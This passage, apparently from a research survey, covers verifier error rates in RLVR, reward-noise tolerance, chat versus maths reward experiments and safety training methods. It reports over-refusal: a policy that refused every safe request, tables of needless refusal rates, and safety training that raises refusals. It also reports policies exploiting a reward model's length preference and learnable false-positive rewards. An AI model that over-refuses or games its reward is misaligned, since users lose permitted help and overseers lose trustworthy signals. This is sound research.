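A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. The average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate for a correct response, and equals the false-positive rate for a wrong one. *J* is the first average minus the second. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate.

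Gupta and Joshi report the rates in the first two rows below, which Cai, Wang and colleagues measured in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The other rows use rates from Xu, He and colleagues for responses by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected | *J* | Accepted responses that are wrong |
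|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | – |
| Public tests, TACO | 12.1% | 0% | 0.88 | 64.5% |
| Format and constraint checks, logic puzzles | 65.2% | 0% | 0.35 | 73.0% |
| Model looking for errors in its own maths | 87.5% | About 0.5% | 0.12 | 46.3% |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy is right half the time, this gap is 2.0 with a perfect verifier, 1.8 with the rule checker and 1.0 with the model verifier. Training with the model verifier therefore pushes the policy towards correct answers about half as hard as training with a perfect verifier would.

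But the TACO tests score almost as high on *J* as the rule checker, although about two thirds of the programs they reward are wrong. *J* also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, though false positives seem to do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' code experiments with *J* fixed at 0.3, final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

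### How much random error training tolerates

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that errors slow training but don't change where it ends up if *J* is positive, that the policy drifts if *J* is zero, and that it gets worse if *J* is negative. When they trained a small model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards, the direction of learning reversed at *J* = 0, as predicted.

The most optimistic results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and, for randomly chosen prompts, reversed the rewards for the whole group of responses. The average score stayed within 1 point of clean training when they reversed up to 20% of groups. It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes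 losses of up to 2.9 points.

Reversing all the rewards in a group is a mild kind of error because it exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still has the right direction, with 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its usual strength. When the rewards of 10% of individual responses were reversed instead, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though with only two runs.

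A group of eight wrong programs with pass-or-fail rewards shows one likely reason. If all eight rewards flip from 0 to 1, they are still equal, so every advantage is zero. But if only one flips, that wrong program gets an advantage of +2.65. When each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip.

Results elsewhere vary widely:

- *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. As Gupta and Joshi report, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.
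- *Noise-corrected GRPO* found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model, according to the same survey.
- *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more compute makes up for a bad verifier. For two small Qwen models on grade-school maths, much of the gap remained even with many more responses per prompt.

The prediction that errors only slow training down assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty, which is why the last two findings seem to contradict it. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by *e*^(*J*/β), compared with *e*^(1/β) when checks are perfect. With β = 0.5, a reference model that solves a problem 20% of the time would reach 65% with perfect checks but only about 40% with *J* = 0.50, however long it trained. With β = 0.05, it would exceed 99% in both cases.

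Random errors are also a poor model of real ones. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a prompt came up, so the errors partly cancelled out over training. A wrong answer key causes the same error every time. If the key to the counting question lists 41, the verifier rejects every 47 and rewards every 41, so *J* is negative on that question even if it is close to 1 on average over the dataset.

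Zhu and Kang tested this kind of error by using a model's own wrong answers as the key. Average accuracy on maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. For BIRD, training on the original 600 examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected versions of them.

They also rechecked the "wrong" answers from Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* and removed the 16.4% that were right or matched another acceptable answer. Training on the remaining wrong answers did no better than rewarding any answer in a box. So at least part of the surprising gain from training on "wrong" answers came from correct answers that had been mislabeled.

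How many reward errors a training run can tolerate depends heavily on their pattern. The most dangerous errors are false positives that a policy can learn to trigger, which can ruin a run even if they are rare at first.

### Where judgement enters a check

Whoever writes unit tests has to decide what the program should do in cases the problem doesn't mention. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which 15.3% of one model's programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong. The others presumably failed because the extended tests checked for behavior the problem hadn't asked for. Having a language model write the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference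 solution.

With proof checking, nearly all the judgement goes into writing the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. They also describe a system that translated maths answers into Lean before proving them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, even though Lean checks proofs very reliably.

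This still differs from preference labelling, because whoever writes a test or an answer key decides once, and anyone can inspect and correct that decision. When Zhu and Kang corrected BIRD, one researcher proposed each change and another checked it, and they disagreed only twice in 600 examples. The second researcher could see the first one's proposal, so this isn't comparable to 73% agreement between independent raters. But it suggests that people can usually settle what a database query should return by discussing it, which is much less likely for how warm an apology should be.

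The table below orders the signals from most to least subjective. This order doesn't reflect accuracy, since a well-made test suite may be wrong less often than a badly configured answer checker.

| Signal | What someone has to judge | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of style and creative writing | Which response they like more | For every pair |
| Expert comparisons of substance | How to weigh accuracy, completeness and usefulness | For every pair |
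| Comparisons by a model | What the instructions should reward; the model then judges each pair | Once per set of instructions |
| Model verifier with a reference answer | What the right answer is; the model then judges whether each response matches it | Once per question |
| Unit tests | Which behaviour to test and what output to expect | Once per problem |
| Answer matching by rules | What the question means, what the answer is and which forms of it to accept | Once per question, plus the shared rules |
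| Proof checking in Lean | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem | Once per theorem |

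## Which reward suits chat and which suits mathematics and code

Developers usually train models on preferences for chat, and on automatic checks for maths and code. People can say which of two apologies they prefer, but they can't mark either one correct. For a maths problem, a program can check whether a solution ends in 47, the correct answer. But this practice has less experimental support than you might expect. Yin and colleagues point out that controlled studies usually give each method its own prompts and test it mainly on its own kind of task, so a difference in results could come from either the reward or the prompts.

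### What makes a task checkable

RLVR needs something to check a response against, such as a reference answer or a test. The check has to take little compute because it runs on every rollout. The policy also has to be able to generate many responses to the same prompt.

Much of mathematics fails the first condition. When Lanchantin and colleagues prepared training problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition maths, they dropped all the proof problems, because comparing final answers can't verify a proof. They also dropped multiple-choice questions, which a policy can get right by guessing, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong.

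Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the ease of scoring short answers has shaped the whole field. In most training datasets, the answers are numbers, options or a few words, while working scientists often need to derive a whole expression, such as a matrix or a piecewise function. When the researchers took questions that require such expressions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and removed the options, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and that of Qwen3-235B from 69.3% to 55.6%. Questions without options are harder anyway, but the researchers also found a model working backwards from the options to the answer.

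Rule-based checkers often fail on such expressions. In 168 cases where a popular rule checker and o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, human labels agreed with o3 94% of the time. Training on these harder answers with a strong language model as the verifier also improved scores on AIME and a multiple-choice science test, where answers are easy to check.

The time needed to check answers rules out many other tasks. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* notes that proofs for a set of ten research-level problems are hard to verify without expert review. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would need about 880,000 hours.

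The apology also fails the third condition, because you couldn't send 16 versions to the same friend and compare the reactions, even if the friend's reaction were a perfect measure of quality. A model that predicted the reaction would allow repeated attempts, but it would be a reward model.

Attempts at the same prompt also have to differ in their results, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths training, about half the prompts in each batch produced only correct or only incorrect responses.

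### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different combinations of prompts and rewards. Every run used PPO and 5,000 prompts, and went through the prompts 15 times. That makes about 61,000 responses per run, which took around three hours on eight GPUs. The prompts came from three pools:

- **Maths:** competition problems with reference answers.
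- **Web:** questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, also with reference answers.
- **Chat:** open-ended requests from UltraFeedback, without reference answers.

The verifier was a set of rules for the maths prompts and a small language model for the web prompts. The 8-billion-parameter reward model could score responses from any pool and used no reference answers. The table gives percentages. The AIME score is the average over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and AlpacaEval is version 2, which corrects for response length.

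| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

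The choice of prompts and reward made little difference on MATH500. The policy trained on chat scored 79.2%, and the one trained on maths with a verifier scored 79.8%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The chat scores differ much more, and both the reward and the prompts contribute. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval with web prompts but only 4.4 with maths prompts, presumably because solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in the qualities that chat users care about. With the reward model, the score rose from 34.3% with maths prompts to 47.8% with web prompts and 61.2% with chat prompts.

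The comparison doesn't include verifier training on chat prompts, because a verifier can't score prompts that have no reference answer. The claim that chat gains require a reward model therefore rests on the maths and web prompts. General-Reasoner-4B gives the claim some support. Another team trained it from the same base model with the same model verifier, on 46 times as many web prompts, and it reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. A lack of data therefore doesn't seem to have limited the verifier runs.

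The chat-trained policy wrote longer responses, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval compared with about 440 for the verifier runs, but length doesn't explain its chat result either. When ArenaHard's scoring controlled for length and formatting, the chat-trained policy still won 77.0% of comparisons, while the policy trained on maths with a verifier won 62.8%.

The results on code are harder to interpret. HumanEval scores rose by 20 to 26 points in every run, although the maths and web pools contained almost no programming. On MBPP, the other set of Python problems, the verifier runs scored 61% to 62% and the reward-model runs 56% to 58%. But none of the runs trained on programs with unit tests, so the experiment doesn't compare a reward model with the kind of check developers would use for code.

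### How much the base model had to learn

Training on maths with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9% without any chat prompts. Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to stop after answering. On ArenaHard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training.

Yin and colleagues think the maths gains, by contrast, reflect better reasoning. Only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20% in the four runs they analysed. However, they counted a response as a reasoning error if it repeated itself endlessly or merely restated the problem, and those failures have more to do with how the base model tends to respond than with its mathematical ability.

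The gains also came quickly, with the MATH500 score reaching 77.2% after one pass through the chat prompts, or about 4,000 responses. That seems too little training to teach a model much mathematics, especially as only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths or statistics. More likely, the training brought out ability the base model already had. Random rewards did the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yin and colleagues didn't include a random-reward run, so it isn't clear how much of the eight-point gain depends on a good reward.

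Chat scores took longer to improve than mathematics scores. With 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000, the policy reached 76.4% on MATH500 but only 34.8% on AlpacaEval. With 3,000, it reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 46.4% on AlpacaEval. The runs with fewer prompts were also shorter, so the extra training may have mattered as much as the extra prompts.

### Harder problems, a larger model and a second judge

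Yin and colleagues conclude that a verifier still helps most on the hardest maths problems. On AIME, the policy trained on maths with a verifier scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the policy trained on chat.

The evidence for this is weak. The three exams have only 90 problems between them, and the chat-trained policy was ahead on the 2024 exam. When the researchers trained one of their mixed configurations twice with different random seeds, the AIME scores differed by 1.5 points. And when they repeated the main runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, the order reversed:

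| Training of the 8B model | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
| Maths, verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| Maths, reward model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 88.4 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.6 | 85.1 |

General-Reasoner-4B is better evidence for verifiers. It scored 16.1% on AIME and solved 44.4% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 38.9% for the maths-trained policy and 36.7% for the chat-trained one. But its training took about 1,500 GPU-hours, while each of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27. Nobody has trained a policy with a reward model on the same prompts and with the same compute, so the extra training could account for the lead.

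The chat advantage is better supported, though its size depends on the judge. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the judge used for the main results, the chat-trained 4B policy scored 31 points higher on AlpacaEval than the maths-trained one. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter, scoring them 21.9% and 8.9%, but that 13-point gap is still far larger than the uncertainty of about 2 points. Two smaller reward models produced the same pattern, with AlpacaEval scores of about 54% and MATH500 scores of 78.6% and 80.0%.

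### Mixing the rewards or applying them in turn

A developer who wants both skills doesn't have to choose one reward. Yin and colleagues tried several combinations on the 4B model:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and chat together, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Maths and chat together, verifier for maths | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
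| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

In the mixed runs, switching the maths half from the reward model to the verifier raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. This trade-off probably depends on the relative size of the two rewards. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's 0 or 1, and didn't test other divisors.

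Training on maths first and chat second gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4B run. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, so the extra training may explain part of that result. On AlpacaEval, the policy scored 61.2% with chat training alone, higher than with maths and chat mixed or with one after the other.

### When chat training damaged maths

Lanchantin and colleagues found almost the opposite. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and used online DPO throughout. The reward came from a verifier for maths problems and from a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then tested each policy on both kinds of task, with GPT-4o judging the chat responses. AMC23 is another set of competition problems.

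| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered the MATH500 score by 12.4 points, which is too large a drop to be noise given standard errors of about 1.6 points. Maths training before the chat stage didn't prevent a drop, and the score fell from 58.7% to 33.3%. Yin and colleagues, however, got their best maths result with the same order. Training on both together avoided nearly all of the loss.

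More surprisingly, maths training after chat training raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.8% to 71.9%. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this is because the chat benchmarks include some maths and coding requests. The 78.8% score for the reverse order is harder to interpret because that run's chat stage used 100,000 WildChat samples, compared with 1,000 prompts in the chat-only run. The maths stage may therefore have contributed little.

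### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is the starting model. A base model can improve a lot from almost any training that teaches it to answer questions, but an instruction-tuned model has already made those gains, so further training on chat can do it more harm.

But Yin and colleagues also ran their recipe on an instruction-tuned Llama model, and it didn't get worse at maths. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.6% on MATH500 and scored 47.2% after chat training with the reward model, compared with 46.8% after maths training with the verifier. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so neither gain is certain, but a 12-point loss would have been obvious. Chat training again led to better chat performance, with a score of 35.1% on AlpacaEval compared with 23.3% after maths training.

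So neither instruction tuning nor the Llama family is enough to cause the damage. The 3B model is smaller and weaker than the one Lanchantin and colleagues used, and it may have had less mathematical skill to lose.

Qwen's exposure to the benchmarks could explain why all of Yin and colleagues' rewards did about equally well. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 had memorized many of the MATH-500 problems. If Qwen3 had too, almost any training might have helped it recall the answers. Yin and colleagues didn't test for this, but their MATH-500 gains were smaller on Llama (between −1.0 and +4.2 points) than on Qwen3-4B-Base, which is consistent with this explanation.

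Exposure can't explain everything, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its scores also rose on the 2026 AIME. (With 32 attempts per problem, the base model overtook both the maths-trained and the chat-trained policies on that exam, but by only two or three problems out of 30.) Exposure also can't explain why chat training made Lanchantin and colleagues' model worse.

The reward models are a more promising explanation. Yin and colleagues suggest that theirs, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, may have learned something about correctness and sound reasoning from its preference data. Athene-RM-8B, which Lanchantin and colleagues used, may have learned less. Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that their policy's chat responses grew longer as it exploited the reward model's preference for length. Results from Yin and colleagues' smaller reward models can't settle this, because those models came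 from the same family and were trained on the same data.

The chat prompts differed too. In Yin and colleagues' pool, 34% came from FLAN, the collection of public language tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had contrasted with what customers actually ask. Many FLAN tasks have a definite answer, so a reward model that favoured correct answers to some extent could have improved accuracy on them. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts from real users and went through them nearly 50 times in a full run, so the policy had more chance to learn behaviour specific to those prompts.

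The algorithm might also have contributed, because online DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which could exaggerate differences between them, such as length. The weak KL penalty in the chat training (β = 0.01) is an unlikely cause, since Yin and colleagues used no penalty and saw no damage. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report whether their chat-trained model reasoned badly or just stopped giving answers in the format the checker expected.

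The reward model and the prompts seem to be the most likely causes, but nobody has changed them one at a time. A good start would be to run Yin and colleagues' recipe with Athene-RM-8B, and then with WildChat prompts.

### What remains of the usual division

The usual advice to use a reward model for chat holds up well. On chat benchmarks, reward-model training on chat prompts beat verifier training by a wide margin for every model in both papers. The web results suggest that developers need both the chat prompts and the reward model.

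For maths, a verifier is the safer choice, although a small model can gain its first several points without one. Chat training with a reward model improved maths in one set of experiments and badly damaged it in the other. When verifier training came first, it never lowered chat scores by more than about a point, but a maths stage after chat training lowered AlpacaEval scores in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

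These experiments also provide little evidence about long reasoning. R1-Zero trained on about 86 times as many responses as each of Yin and colleagues' main runs, and its response limit eventually reached 65,536 tokens, compared with 3,072 in theirs. A reward model might well match a verifier on short solutions and do worse on long ones, where a fluent mistake in the middle is easier to miss, but their experiments can't test that.

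### Open problems and everyday research

Meta AI Research's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) distinguishes competition problems, which already have a solution, from open research, which has no answer key. This distinction matters less for mathematics because Lean can check a proof using only a formal statement of the problem, without a known proof to compare it with.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. For the results without Lean versions, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

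OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented three more results on October 26. One proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves focus, and another disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had Lean proofs for the first two, while experts were still reviewing the physics result.

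OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to credit RLVR for these proofs. Its October 6 announcement covers compute, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the training. Lean may therefore have supplied rewards during training or only checked the finished proofs. OpenAI described the model behind an earlier result, on the unit distance problem in geometry, as a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics, but the training could still have included plenty of maths.

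Most research work has no automatic checker like Lean. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October round, the leading models scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the employee standard.

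Training on easily checked tasks could produce this kind of gap between benchmarks and real work, but Epoch didn't test how training affects it. Hong and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including that developers sometimes train for the benchmarks themselves. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather context and use tools, which many benchmarks don't.

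## Safety training between rules and judgement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is too much. Most people who ask want to avoid an accidental overdose, but a few may be thinking of harming themselves. A program can tell fairly reliably whether a reply refuses, for instance by looking for phrases like "I can't help with that", but whether it should have refused is a matter of judgement. That depends on who is probably asking, what else they have written, and how much risk the developer will accept to help everyone else.

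*AlphaAlign* (2025) turns this into a checkable task by labelling every training prompt harmful or harmless. The safety reward depends on whether the model refuses the prompts labelled harmful and answers the ones labelled harmless. If the paracetamol question is labelled harmless, a wrong answer gets the same safety reward as a right one, and if it is labelled harmful, a curt refusal gets the same reward as a kind one. The check is objective only because someone has already made the difficult decision about whether each prompt is harmful.

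People and programs sometimes disagree about that decision. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared automatic and human labels on nearly 6,000 prompts. People agreed with 85% of the automatic "answer this" labels and 90% of the "refuse firmly" labels.

### Rewards from comparisons

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to this problem in 2022. They collected some comparisons of which response was more helpful and others of which was more harmful. On the paracetamol question the two kinds of comparison can conflict, because a full answer is more helpful and a refusal may look safer. A reward model trained on both gives each response a single score, so which response scores higher depends on the mix of data.

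The mix of examples in safety data is easy to get wrong. When Mu and colleagues trained a reward model partly on human safety comparisons, the resulting policy refused every safe request in their test. Safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but it contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before the policy would answer safe requests again. Vague instructions also led some raters to prefer replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

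Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains separate models to score helpfulness as a reward *r* and harm as a cost *c*. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The policy trains on *r* − λ*c*, and λ rises whenever the average cost is above the limit. Suppose a detailed answer about paracetamol has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1.5, while a cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. The cautious answer scores higher once λ exceeds 0.4. The developer sets the limit directly instead of adjusting the mix of data. But because the limit applies to an average, many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

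Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a language model guided by written principles, instead of people, to judge which response is less harmful. Mu and colleagues object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful, which is what makes the paracetamol question difficult.

### Rule Based Rewards

In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, Mu and colleagues tried to leave less to the model's judgement. They broke OpenAI's instructions into short true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgemental". Rules then rank the combinations of true and false statements. When a request calls for a firm refusal, the top-ranked reply apologizes and declines without judging the user. Requests involving self-harm call for a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's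 feelings.

A language model grades each statement, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. The total reward adds these numbers, with weights *w*, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair in which the rules rank one reply higher, the loss is the larger of 0 and 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better), where *R* is a reply's score. If the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a harmful answer and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the loss is 2.5. If the weighted statements then add 1.5 to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the answer, the scores swap and the loss falls to zero. With only about 20 weights for each type of reply, fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

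The researchers used only 518 human-labelled replies to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

The table compares three large policies. Researchers on the team graded the replies in the middle columns. The last column covers 790 real chatbot prompts that a filter had flagged as unsafe, and Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, judged the replies.

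| Training | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals | Unsafe replies to flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| With human safety comparisons | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Mu and colleagues combine safety and willingness to answer into one F1 score, which is 97.1 for the policy trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human comparisons. This score weights unsafe replies and needless refusals equally, but on the flagged prompts the policy trained with rules gave four times as many unsafe replies as the other. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the human comparisons.

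The rules also didn't remove the trade-off between unsafe answers and needless refusals. In further runs, changing the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer still reduced one error while increasing the other. But adding the rules to an overcautious reward model, trained on human safety comparisons, reduced needless refusals by 16%.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) lists this method as RLVR. It could equally be called RLHF with some of the preferences written down, since a language model does the grading and a preference-trained reward model supplies part of the reward.

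### Graders that have the written policy

OpenAI later gave the grader the policy itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, Deliberative Alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3. A model first answers safety-related prompts with the relevant policy in view, and a judge model removes the unsafe answers. SFT then trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy deleted from the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that depends on whether the model was right to refuse or comply.

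Rewarding that decision made o3 sensitive to wording. It gave full technical details when asked about igniting a firework compound, but it refused when the researchers asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious way.

For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored what the reply contains. One score, *s*, measures how well the reply follows the policy and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. For example, a very detailed answer to the paracetamol question with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 would get 0.18, a bare refusal with *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1 would get 0.20, and general advice plus a poison helpline with *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1 would get 0.70. Multiplying the scores gives a fully unsafe reply no reward, however helpful it is. Adding them would give a fully unsafe but very helpful reply as much as a safe but useless one.

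Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new reward gave safer replies than the other model to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe replies to clearly harmless or malicious ones. A reasoning model graded the replies, so the result depends partly on how that model interprets OpenAI's policy.

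Graded scores also suit GRPO better than pass-or-fail rewards, because the policy learns nothing from a group of replies that all get the same reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that pass-or-fail safety rewards left most groups without a training signal. It instead uses the judge's probability that a reply is harmful, though needless refusals on borderline prompts remained a problem.

Other developers and researchers separate safety from helpfulness in different ways. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation score for harmful prompts and a helpfulness score for harmless ones, which worked better than one preference reward for both. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. *Rethinking GRPO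 for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that continued safety training can gradually increase needless refusals if nothing counteracts them.

### What a written rule gains and loses

A written rule applies the same standard to every reply, and developers can change it quickly. When Mu and colleagues reworded a grader's instructions, the change applied to all their data at once. With human labels, they might have had to discard data or collect it again, and they sometimes found a mistake only after a full training run. But the researchers still had to check the grader's errors and revise its instructions several times.

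Rules can fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the rule for the paracetamol question is to give the limit printed on the packet. That is good advice for most adults but could be dangerous for someone who has just mentioned liver disease. A careful human rater might notice the problem, but a grader checking a fixed list of statements is unlikely to. The same error then affects every similar reply.

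A broader rule covers more cases but leaves more to the grader. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything that closely resembled a request for advice or instructions. Under the newer one, the test is whether a reply would make harm materially easier, so the model can describe car thieves' methods in general terms but not in usable detail. The grader must judge where general terms end. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models that look safe on average can still give unsafe general answers, or change their behaviour when someone slightly rewords a request.

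### What training on maths and code does to refusals

Rewards for correct maths or code don't measure safety, so it isn't obvious whether RLVR will preserve or weaken a model's refusals, and recent studies have reached different conclusions.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found almost no damage. Across five sets of harmful prompts, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 points on average, while SFT on reasoning examples raised it by 24.8. But the average hides a pattern. These are the percentages of harmful answers on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

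| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9 | 27.5 |
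| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Only the maths model improved, and it had started out answering most harmful requests. The other four RLVR models got slightly worse. Most of these changes could be noise, but the 32B model's 5.8-point rise is nearly four standard errors. The results support the claim that RLVR damages safety much less than SFT does, but not the claim that it does no damage.

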